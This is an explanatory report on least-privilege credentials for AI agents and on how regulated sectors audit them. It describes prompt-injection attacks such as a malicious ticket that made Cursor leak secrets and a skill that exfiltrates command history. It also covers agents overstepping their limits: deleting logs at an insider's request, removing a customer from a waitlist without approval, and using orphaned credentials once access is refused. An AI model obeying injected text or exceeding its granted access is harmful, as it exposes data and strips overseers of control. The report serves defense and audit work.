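# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents and how to audit them in regulated sectors

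## What credentials an agent holds and what least privilege asks

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a payment. Most business systems reject callers who cannot identify themselves, so the agent needs credentials, which are the tokens, keys, passwords or certificates that let their holder use a system. Least privilege is the principle that each agent should have only the access its task needs. Banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations often have a legal duty to restrict access, and an auditor may ask them to prove that they did.

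A hypothetical bank uses an agent to check its bills. The agent reads supplier invoices in one shared folder, as well as purchase orders, which record what the bank ordered and at what price. It also maintains the matching scripts, short programs in one code repository that compare invoices with orders. Its owners describe it as "limited to one folder and one account", but that description leaves out the purchase orders and the repository.

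### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a clerk at the bank asks the agent to check this week's invoices from one supplier. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model does not run anything itself.

1. The application around the model sends it the clerk's request, with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each tool takes.
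2. The model returns a structured request: the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance "read file" and the path of an invoice.
3. The application runs the operation and collects the result.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added.
5. The model asks for another tool, which starts the cycle again from step 3, or it gives its final answer.

The credential is used in step 3. The storage system that holds the invoices has no contact with the model. It receives an ordinary file request from a program, checks the attached credential, and returns the file or an error. The request doesn't show why the model chose that file or whether the clerk would have wanted it.

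The model receives only the description of a tool and the result of each call, so the application can keep the key out of the text that the model reads. This protection weakens if a tool runs shell commands, because a command can print any file its account can open. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent with a shell and a broad account may therefore hold more credentials than anyone meant to give it.

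A list of what an agent can do also has to include tools that run outside the organisation. For example, Anthropic runs web search and certain code tools on its own servers, where a single request can set off several searches before the application receives a response.

### Tokens, scopes and service accounts

The crudest way to give a program access is to hand it a person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password. It gains far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit that access to some of the data or to a period of time. To shut out one program, the owner must change the password, which shuts out all the others too.

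OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a specific scope, lifetime and other attributes of the access. Hardt's example is a customer who wants to let a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving the service her password. She signs in at an authorisation server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token. The service presents the token to the site, which validates it and releases the photos.

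A scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential allows. The invoice agent's token might have a scope that covers only reading files in the shared folder. The bank can issue such a token only if the storage system supports it. If the narrowest scope the system offers is "read all files", the token will allow too much. Static API keys are usually worse. NIST describes them as giving broad access with no finer division, and notes that neither a static key nor a bearer token proves who is presenting it, so anyone who obtains the string can use it.

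A short lifetime limits the harm from a stolen access token. But OAuth also allows refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. An agent whose access token lasts an hour may therefore keep its access for much longer, which someone who checks only the access token's lifetime in the settings could miss.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and its latest version dates from July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Under draft text for the protocol, a connecting program should request only the scopes that its intended operations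 need, but if the server gives no guidance on scope, the program requests every scope on the server's published list. The drafters intend that list to be minimal, so in this case least privilege depends on how carefully someone wrote the list.

A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* states that an application signed in as a service account can access everything the account can access. If an administrator attaches a service account to a virtual machine, the applications on that machine can all act as the account. With the right permission, a user or another service account can also impersonate it and gain the same access. A single account gives a program one identity, but that account's access can range from reading one folder to administering every server in a project.

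The alternative, common on developers' own computers, is to run the agent under an employee's account. The agent then has whatever access the employee has, and the logs attribute its actions to the employee. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and defines it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. An agent that borrows a person's account is not a separate principal, so an auditor will struggle to hold anyone to account for what it does.

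### The principle and the reasons for it

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper lists least privilege as one of eight design principles. The principle is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". University courses still teach from the original page, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in the lecture slides *Principles*.

Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do less harm when an accident or error occurs. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces the interactions among them, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely. Having fewer of them also makes audits easier, because investigators have fewer programs to examine if someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

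All of this applies to agents too, and they add another source of harm. A language model may follow instructions in the material it reads, so an outsider who can get an agent to read their text may be able to steer it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A malicious ticket in a task tracker caused Cursor to leak secrets from the code repository and cloud credentials from elsewhere on the developer's machine. The attack worked only where the developer had switched off the step that asks a person to confirm each action. The invoice agent faces the same risk every day because outsiders write the invoices.

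### Why an agent is harder to fit than a fixed program

A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs and show them to the user at installation, and a reviewer can read the code to check whether each one is necessary. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this approach does not work for agents, because there is no fixed program to analyse. The model picks its steps at run time, based on an instruction in ordinary language and whatever the tools return.

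In one example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where developers store code and track work, saying that the job is done. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, but to touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have specified those permissions before the user typed the instruction. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The system could delete the agent's working text and derive new permissions from scratch, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. If the system keeps the text, it has to set the new permissions while material from untrusted sources is still present. Most deployments ignore the problem and typically give an agent the same access to all its tools, whatever its current task.

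Even an agent that holds only the credentials its task requires may misuse them. For example, a coding agent may need a secret key to upload a finished program to a server. Access control can determine whether the agent gets the key, but it cannot ensure that the agent uses the key only for that upload.

In February 2026 Booth and colleagues, writing for NIST, asked the public how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also asked about an agent that gains new tools as it works and combines data from several sources. Each source may be harmless alone, but someone still has to judge how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user may see it. NIST took comments until April. In a later post that draws on them, it recommends tightly scoped authorisations and points to newer standards that can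 express a grant in finer detail. It is still unsettled what access to grant when nobody knows the agent's steps in advance, and NIST plans further guidance.

The difficulty varies, however, and the GitLab example is one of the harder cases. Christodorescu and colleagues write as though agents had no developer, only a user with a request. That description fits a general browser agent much better than the bank's invoice agent, which does roughly the same job each day with tools its owners chose. The owners know it must read the folder, but they cannot know in advance which purchase orders it will need to resolve a mismatch, or which script it will have to change when a supplier redesigns its invoices.

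Whoever grants an agent access will sometimes give it more than the task needs (an over-grant) or less (an under-grant). Saltzer and Schroeder, on the page that Levchenko reprints, argue that under-grants are the safer mistake. People soon notice when a system wrongly refuses access, but a system that wrongly allows it may go on doing so unnoticed through normal use. They therefore advise starting from no access and adding permissions for stated reasons.

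The argument holds for agents, with one qualification. A fixed program usually stops with an error when a request is refused, but an agent may try another way. NIST warns that even under strict limits an agent may exploit a vulnerability or pick up orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody looks after them. If the agent then finishes the job, the owners see a completed task and won't learn that the grant was too small unless somebody records refusals and reads the record.

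### Direct permission, indirect reach and total reach

A direct permission is an operation that the agent's own credentials allow it to perform on a resource. The invoice agent has direct permission to read files in the shared folder, read purchase orders and change scripts in the repository.

Indirect reach is what the agent can cause through other programs, accounts or people, beyond its direct permissions. If a nightly job runs the matching scripts under an account that can approve payments, the agent could release money by editing a script, even though its own credentials don't let it access that money.

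An agent's total reach is its direct permissions plus its indirect reach. To limit damage, least privilege has to limit total reach.

An access list covers only part of this. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal's "domain" as the set of objects it can currently access directly, and most permission screens still show something close to that. The owners' phrase about one folder and one account also describes direct access, but it omits some of the agent's direct permissions and the nightly job.

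### What an audit does

An audit starts from a requirement, such as "the invoice agent holds only the access its task needs". The organisation answers with a control, a measure that it relies on to prevent or detect a failure. At the bank, a named manager might review the agent's permissions every month and remove any that the task does not use. The auditor then looks for audit evidence, the records or test results that support a conclusion about whether the control exists and works. The auditor first checks the control's design, which means asking whether the review would catch an over-grant if the manager carried it out properly. A review that lists only folder permissions would fail this test because it would miss the repository. The auditor then checks the control's operation. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountancy candidates,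 defines this as whether the control worked as designed, and was performed by the right person or system at the right frequency, throughout the period under test. It adds that asking people is not enough, and that auditors should inspect records, observe the work or perform the control again themselves. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, the auditor gives an opinion on whether those controls are effective as of the company's year-end. A bank that wants to claim its permission review worked all year needs evidence from the whole year, because a clean permission list from December would not show that the other eleven monthly reviews worked.

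## What access rules in regulated sectors already require

Most access rules are older than AI agents. Some apply to any account or program and others only to people, so whether a rule covers an agent depends on its wording.

The rules also differ in legal force. Four are law: the US health-data rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and 21 CFR Part 11, the US regulation on electronic records at drug makers and other firms that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds shops and payment processors through their contracts with banks and card companies. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of a service provider against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants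 (AICPA). Customers often require one, although the law doesn't. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must apply and private firms adopt by choice or by contract.

| Rule | What the organisation must limit | Who reviews access, and how often | Is an agent covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, control AC-6 | Any access that assigned tasks do not need | The organisation, at an interval it sets | Yes, as a process acting for a user |
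| HIPAA | Access to electronic health records, and how much of a record staff use | The organisation, with no fixed interval | Yes under the Security Rule, as a software program; the minimum-necessary rule lists only staff |
| PCI DSS, requirements 7 and 8 | Access to card data and connected systems | Management confirms the result: every six months for user accounts, at a risk-based interval for application and system accounts | Yes, as an application or system account |
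| Sarbanes-Oxley | Access that could lead to a material error in the accounts | Management assesses controls yearly, as does an outside auditor at larger companies; no interval for access reviews | Only through its effect on the accounts |
| SOC 2, criteria CC6.1 to CC6.3 | Access to protected information | The company, periodically; the accountant tests this | Yes, in explanatory notes that mention software |
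| DORA technical standards | Access beyond what a user needs to know or use | Staff whom the firm appoints, at least yearly, or every six months for systems behind critical or important functions | Yes, as a system that accesses the firm's information |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Use of systems that hold regulated records | The company checks identification codes and passwords periodically | Not by name; the text authorises individuals |

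### AC-6 and its blanks

AC-6 is the plainest statement of least privilege in these texts. It requires an organisation to allow "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the access necessary for assigned tasks. The bank's invoice agent is such a process whether it runs under a service account or a clerk's login. NIST's discussion adds that an organisation may need to create extra processes, roles and accounts to achieve least privilege. For instance, the bank might use one account to read invoices and another to change the matching scripts.

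Much of the catalogue has blanks for each organisation to fill in. Enhancement AC-6(7), an optional addition to the basic control, requires a review of privileges, but each organisation chooses how often and for which roles or classes of users. If the bank fills in "administrators, every year", AC-6(7) doesn't require anyone to review the agent's service account. A separate control, AC-2, does require account reviews, again at an interval the organisation chooses. Auditors therefore have to read the filled-in version, because they can learn little about how often anyone reviews an agent's access from a claim to "comply with AC-6".

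Some AC-2 enhancements also suit agents well. One disables accounts after a set period of inactivity, which would catch an agent that a team has abandoned. Another restricts an account to certain hours or days. If the invoice agent works only on weekday mornings, its account can be blocked the rest of the week.

Enhancement AC-6(8) addresses a problem similar to indirect reach. NIST warns that when a program runs with more privilege than the person who starts it, that person may indirectly gain privileges beyond those assigned to them. The enhancement requires an organisation to prevent software it specifies from running this way. But NIST's standard control sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems omit AC-6(8), so an agency has to add it. STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege* lists AC-6 itself only in the moderate and high sets. The latest release of the catalogue, issued in August 2025,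 focuses on software updates and patches (NIST, 2025).

### Health records

The HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) publishes it as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The rule's access-control standard allows access only to "persons or software programs" that the organisation has granted access rights. A hospital's AI agent therefore needs its own access rights, even if it is a tool of someone who already has them.

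The hospital must also give each user a unique name or number for tracking. It is less clear whether an agent counts as a user, because the rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, and "entity" could mean only an organisation or could include a program. Giving each agent a separate identity satisfies both readings. NIST says shared credentials are particularly harmful in financial transactions and the sharing of health information, because the parties need to be able to prove who acted.

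The hospital has two further duties after it grants access. Under the audit-controls standard, it must have a means of recording and examining activity in systems that contain health information. It must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. Both duties apply whoever or whatever caused the activity, so they cover agents without any need to settle definitions.

The rule labels its detailed specifications "required" or "addressable". Unique identification and the review of activity records are required. The specifications on granting, reviewing and modifying access are addressable, so an organisation must assess whether each measure is reasonable in its setting. If it decides against a measure, it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. A hospital without a scheduled review of its agents' access may therefore still comply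 if it has documented its reasons and adopted an equivalent measure where reasonable. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2021) explained that an organisation's procedures should keep each staff member's access appropriate to their role, but it was discussing the workforce, not software.

The minimum-necessary rule limits how much health information people use. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR, requires a hospital to identify which people or classes of people in its workforce need health information and which categories they need. The hospital must then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. An agent isn't a member of the workforce, so a hospital could complete the first step without listing any agents, but it would still be responsible for what an agent does with the records. The same section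 forbids using an entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify it, so an agent that loads whole records to answer a question about one bill would be hard to defend.

The minimum-necessary standard does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for records for that purpose (UNC School of Government, 2013). This exception does not mention a hospital's own internal use of records, so a hospital can't exempt an agent on its wards from the standard just because the agent helps with treatment.

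If an outside company runs the agent and handles health information for the hospital, the Security Rule treats that company as a business associate. The hospital needs a written contract in which the company agrees to comply with the rule and report security incidents. The contract makes the company accountable but does not by itself limit what the agent can open.

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, proposed in January 2025, would rewrite much of this. Among other changes, it would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable specifications, which would make reviewing access rights mandatory. It has not become law. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that the government's regulatory agenda has moved the projected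 date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. The agenda also now lists the proposal as a long-term action, which LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, describes as a rule on which an agency expects no action within twelve months. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, cautions that such dates are only projections. The rule first published in 2003 still binds hospitals, and eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, in a copy from July 2026, records no amendment to the access and audit standards since 2013. An auditor who marks a hospital down for missing something that only the 2025 proposal would require is applying a rule that is not yet in force.

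### Card data

PCI DSS is the most explicit of these texts about accounts that belong to software. In version 4.0.1, requirement 7.2.5 limits application and system accounts to the least privilege the application needs to operate, and to the systems that specifically require them. Requirement 7.2.5.1 adds a periodic review. The company sets the interval through a documented risk analysis, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Both requirements became mandatory in March 2025 and apply to an agent with its own service account.

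Requirement 7.2.6 allows ordinary users to query stores of card data only through applications or other programmatic methods, and the actions they can take must depend on their role. If a company connects an agent to the database through one broad account and lets all staff ask it questions about card data, their queries go through a program, as required, but the answers depend on the agent's access rather than each person's role. The company would have to make the agent, or preferably the database, enforce the role of whoever is asking.

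Requirement 8 covers account authentication. If a person could log in with an application's account, the company must prevent this except in special circumstances, when it must be able to trace every action to an individual. The company also must not leave the password for such an account in scripts, configuration files or source code. This rule applies only to passwords for accounts that someone could log in with, so it may not cover an API key in an agent's configuration file, although misuse of the key could do just as much damage.

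### Company accounts and service providers

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, those controls should provide reasonable assurance that transactions happen only with management's authorisation, and that the company will prevent or promptly detect any unauthorised use of its assets that could materially affect the accounts. The Act contains no rule on least privilege, but companies need to restrict access to meet this standard, because management could hardly give that assurance if anyone could post entries to the ledger. Many companies review access to their accounting systems every quarter, but they chose that interval themselves or their auditors suggested it.

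Whether an agent is in scope depends on whether it can affect the figures. The invoice agent maintains scripts that payments depend on, though a hurried assessment might leave it out because it can't post to the ledger. The PCAOB's auditing standard AS 2201 treats program changes as a subject for testing alongside access to programs, which makes the agent's write access to the repository important.

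SOC 2 gives companies more freedom in how they control access. Criterion CC6.1 covers the technical means of restricting access. CC6.2 requires a company to register and authorise users before issuing credentials, and to remove the credentials when the authorisation ends. CC6.3 requires it to grant, change and withdraw access according to roles and responsibilities, with consideration for least privilege and segregation of duties. The AICPA's accompanying points of focus mention periodic review and software that needs its own credentials, but these are illustrations, and a company can meet the criteria by other means. Two providers with clean SOC 2 reports may treat their agents quite differently, so a customer has to read the description of the controls and the accountant's tests.

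### European finance and drug manufacturing

DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. The European Commission set out the detailed access rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, a set of technical standards adopted under DORA. Article 20 of that regulation requires firms to uniquely identify and authenticate the "natural persons and systems" that access their information, which covers an agent. The more specific duty to provide a unique account applies to staff, including those of outside technology providers.

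Article 21 bases access rights on need to know, need to use and least privilege. It sets the firmest timetable of the rules here, requiring firms to update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Firms must also segregate duties so that no one holds a combination of access rights they could use to get round controls. Reviewing each permission separately would not meet this requirement, because two permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

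21 CFR Part 11 dates from 1997 and was written for human operators. A drug maker must limit access to authorised individuals and check that only they can alter a record or perform the operation at hand. The system must keep time-stamped audit trails of operators' entries and actions. Each electronic signature belongs to one individual, and only its owner may use it. An agent may draft a batch record, but it cannot sign it with a chemist's code and password. Whether an agent may alter a record under its own account is less clear, since the text provides only for authorised individuals. The cautious solution is to treat the agent as part of the computer system and make a named person responsible for each change it makes, though Part 11 does not state this explicitly.

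### Guidance written for agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the most detailed official advice on agents' access, a guide it had written with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is advisory, so no firm breaks a law merely by departing from it. According to its disclaimer, the material is general and should not be relied on as legal advice.

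One scenario in the guide closely resembles the bank's situation. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. In this pattern, which security specialists call a confused deputy, someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step in it is ordinary.

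In a second scenario, an agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to delete logs.

The guide's recommendations go beyond the binding rules in several places.

- Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the organisation should regularly compare its registry of agents with the agents actually running.
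- A central system should check identity and authorisation at every request, so that an approval given at start-up does not linger after circumstances change.
- Credentials should expire when the job ends, and high-impact actions should need credentials issued for the occasion.
- Agents should be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out much of the work that regulated firms would like agents to do, including anything with patient records. But the same guide recommends human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if nobody used agents for them. The restriction makes most sense as a starting point while security methods mature. A hospital that gives an agent access to patient records goes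 beyond that starting point and ought to have written reasons for doing so.

Tasks that few people would class as high-risk, such as booking a gym class, can also go wrong. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guide to a case reported by ABC News. An AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the booking system was supposed to allow. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo.

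Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event that MeriTalk (2026) covered in October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

NIST is working on control overlays, which are closer to a checklist. Each overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how they apply. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the page for this project, which began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so anyone searching for the work needs both names. In early December the page listed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposed use cases. The draft NIST had posted there, an annotated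 outline from January, dealt with predictive AI.

NIST's separate project on agent identity is no further along. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments on its February concept paper and opened an online collection of resources. But NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the status as soliciting comments, and describes a potential project whose scope is undecided. A firm can't accurately tell its auditor that it follows "the NIST standard for agents", because NIST hasn't written one. The firm can say that it applies AC-6 to its agents, which the auditor can test.

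### What a review of entitlements misses

Most of these access rules require periodic checks of what an account is entitled to do. Suppose a manager at the bank reviews the invoice agent's account in January and again in July. Both times, the account passes because its list of permissions includes only those the agent's task needs. The list doesn't show that the nightly job, which can approve payments, runs the agent's scripts about 180 times between the two reviews.

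The SP 800-53 catalogue does contain controls that cover more than access. AC-4, for example, regulates where information may travel, which NIST explicitly contrasts with who may access it. One of its enhancements lets an organisation require human review of particular flows, so the bank could hold back every script the agent has changed until a person has read it. But AC-4 only enforces the flow policy the organisation has written. If nobody at the bank has noticed that the scripts lead to payments, the policy won't mention them, and the flow of invoices into the agent and the flow of scripts out of it will both look legitimate.

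AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify duties that different individuals should perform and to set access accordingly. NIST notes that violations can span several systems and tells organisations to consider all those systems. A careful reader would object that whoever writes the payment scripts can in effect approve payments. But the control is about individuals, and the bank's records show separate accounts for the agent and the nightly job, each with a single duty.

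Separating duties also protects less well when agents do the work. It works with people because two employees would have to collude to commit fraud, and most won't. If one agent prepares a payment and a second agent approves it, a malicious instruction in the invoice might steer both without any collusion, because both read the same text.

DORA's ban on dangerous combinations of access rights has a similar limit if a firm checks each account's rights separately, because the danger here comes from combining the agent's rights with the nightly job's. HIPAA's activity reviews cover events rather than entitlements, but only after the events have happened.

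The rules for financial audits come closer to addressing the problem. AS 2201 requires the auditor to understand how transactions begin and how the company authorises, processes and records them. An auditor who traces a payment back from the bank's ledger will reach the nightly job, then the scripts, and then the list of those who can change them, which includes the agent. Auditors will only do this if the payments are large enough to matter to the accounts. HIPAA requires a hospital to assess the potential risks to its records accurately and thoroughly. This risk analysis could lead the hospital to do a similar trace, but the rule does not prescribe a method for finding the risks.

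## Working out the access a task needs

AC-6 and PCI DSS both require an organisation to limit an agent to the access its work needs, but neither explains how to work out what access that is. Someone at the bank has to turn "check this week's invoices from one supplier" into a list of permissions that a storage system and a database can enforce.

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the task with its limits: which supplier, which week, and what counts as finished.
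2. List the steps, including rare ones, such as looking up an old order when a price doesn't match.
3. For each step, note the tool, the values the agent will pass to it and the data it needs back.
4. Find the permissions that would allow each step. If several would, compare what else each one allows.
5. Run the task with only those permissions, then remove them one at a time and see whether it still finishes correctly.
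6. Record a reason for each permission that remains, so that a reviewer can challenge it later.

Steps 2 and 3 cause most of the difficulty, because the model chooses its actions only when it runs. There are four main ways to complete these steps: a person lists the permissions needed, the organisation reviews past use and removes unused permissions, software derives the list from the agent's plan, or a model predicts it from the task description.

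### Five levels at which to set a limit

| Level | What the organisation decides | The invoice agent, checking one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can see | File reading and order lookup, but not script editing |
| Calls | Whether a particular call may go ahead now | Order lookup only after the agent has read an invoice |
| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | This supplier's invoices and order numbers only |
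| Returned data | How much comes back | Prices and quantities, without the supplier's bank details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A helper that adds up totals gets one invoice and no order lookup |

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that an injected instruction, a hallucinated plan or a single wrong step can trigger any high-risk tool the agent can see, so it matters which tools are visible. But agent frameworks often control only which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several that do not authorise each call by default. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend an authorisation decision on every call, as does the cyber security agencies' guide.

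Even a check on each call may be too coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. An ordinary OAuth scope can allow transfers but does not specify the amount or the recipient, so the same token would let the agent send any sum to anyone.

Limits on data apply to what an agent sends as well as what it receives. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes unnecessary personal data from what an agent sends to its tools, although its 90 test scenarios used simulated models. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a limit on a coding agent's access for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text, and sub-agents can receive only access within that limit.

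### A person writes the list

The invoice agent's owners could list the access it needs from their knowledge of the job. A reviewer can read the list before the agent runs, and nothing in an invoice can change it. This is the obvious method for an agent that does roughly the same work every day.

But the owners probably know the job better than they know the permission system, and the names of permissions can mislead. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that Mail.Read in Microsoft's Outlook is not a smaller version of Mail.ReadWrite, although the names suggest it is. They also note that fixed lists of permissions suit changing tasks poorly, and that people who configure their own agents often grant too much access for convenience.

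### Past use shows what to remove

The bank could instead give the agent broad access for a trial period, record which permissions it uses and remove the others. This finds permissions that nobody remembers granting. But a log from March to May won't contain the year-end reconciliation, so the agent may fail in December.

A log also records what the agent used, which may be more than it needed, so a permission list based on past use can include access the task doesn't require. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that extend an agent. One skill, "deep-work", tracks a user's working sessions. When the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also has the agent collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside recipient.

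SkillScope tests whether a task needs an action by removing the action and running the task again. It classes a sensitive action as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it. The same action can be necessary for one request and excessive for another, so SkillScope generates many tasks for each skill. It found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces.

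The bank could run a similar test by removing the agent's access to purchase orders. It should put a wrong price in the test invoice, because an agent that never looked at the order could approve a correct invoice by luck.

None of this works unless the organisation knows which tools the agent has. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the agent's code for possible tools, prompts the agent to use each one, and keeps those that appear in the execution record. Across 500 test agents built from a pool of 20 tools, the system found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. It then labels each tool, by default as high-risk if it makes lasting changes and low-risk if it only reads.

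AgenTRIM adjusts which tools the agent can see at each step. If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, it can use all the low-risk ones. If it proposes only high-risk tools, it gets just those. If it proposes a mixture, it gets the low-risk tools and has to wait for the others. A language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call based on a short summary of progress.

Betser and colleagues also measure the tool usage rate, the share of available tools that an agent actually uses. A low rate suggests that the agent has more access than it needs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads, the rate under AgenTRIM was about 25% overall and 100% for high-risk tools. The 100% figure is unsurprising, because the agent gets a high-risk tool only by proposing to use it. The protection comes mainly from the model that approves the calls, and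 its summary draws on tool results that an attacker may have written. The default labels also suit regulated work poorly. They class reading as low-risk, so a hospital's agent would keep every tool that reads patient records unless the hospital changed the labels.

### Software derives the list from the agent's plan

MiniScope starts with a service's public documentation, which states which scopes allow each operation. It ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does and more. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

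minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't. Each call in the plan needs at least one included scope that allows it. A scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the lowest total weight, because services often accept any of several scopes for the same operation. Google Calendar does this for 24 of its 37 operations.

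MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent does not already hold. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the approved scopes. This added 1–6% to running time.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same plans and documentation to language models from 2025. The proprietary models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests, and the open ones for 20–34%. The researchers also ran their solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested too much access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations when 32 were enough. The scopes allowed it to change and delete email, although it offered only reading.

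The solver's calculation is easy to audit, since anyone with the saved plan and the documentation can repeat it. But if a malicious email has already influenced the plan, the solver will work out exactly the permissions that the attack needs, and the only safeguard left is the person who approves them. MiniScope also does not stop misuse within an approved scope, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

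### A model predicts the list from the task description

The task description is a safer starting point than a plan, because the user usually writes it before the agent has read anything from outsiders. It is not completely safe, because users sometimes paste in text they didn't write.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft rules about tools and their arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes new rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

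Progent uses a solver to determine whether each proposed change to an agent's access rules narrows or widens access. It applies narrowing changes immediately but holds widening ones for approval. If an email instructs the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker and the model proposes a rule to allow it, the solver will detect that the rule widens access, and Progent will not apply it without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the solver only compares each set of rules with the previous set, so it cannot detect whether the first set allowed too much access.

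PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, works out the exact call that each service should expect. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, provided the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Conventional software extracts the one transfer that Chase should expect: a quarter of the balance, to Citi, if the balance is over $1,000.
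3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature that ties the figure to the request.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed figure. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

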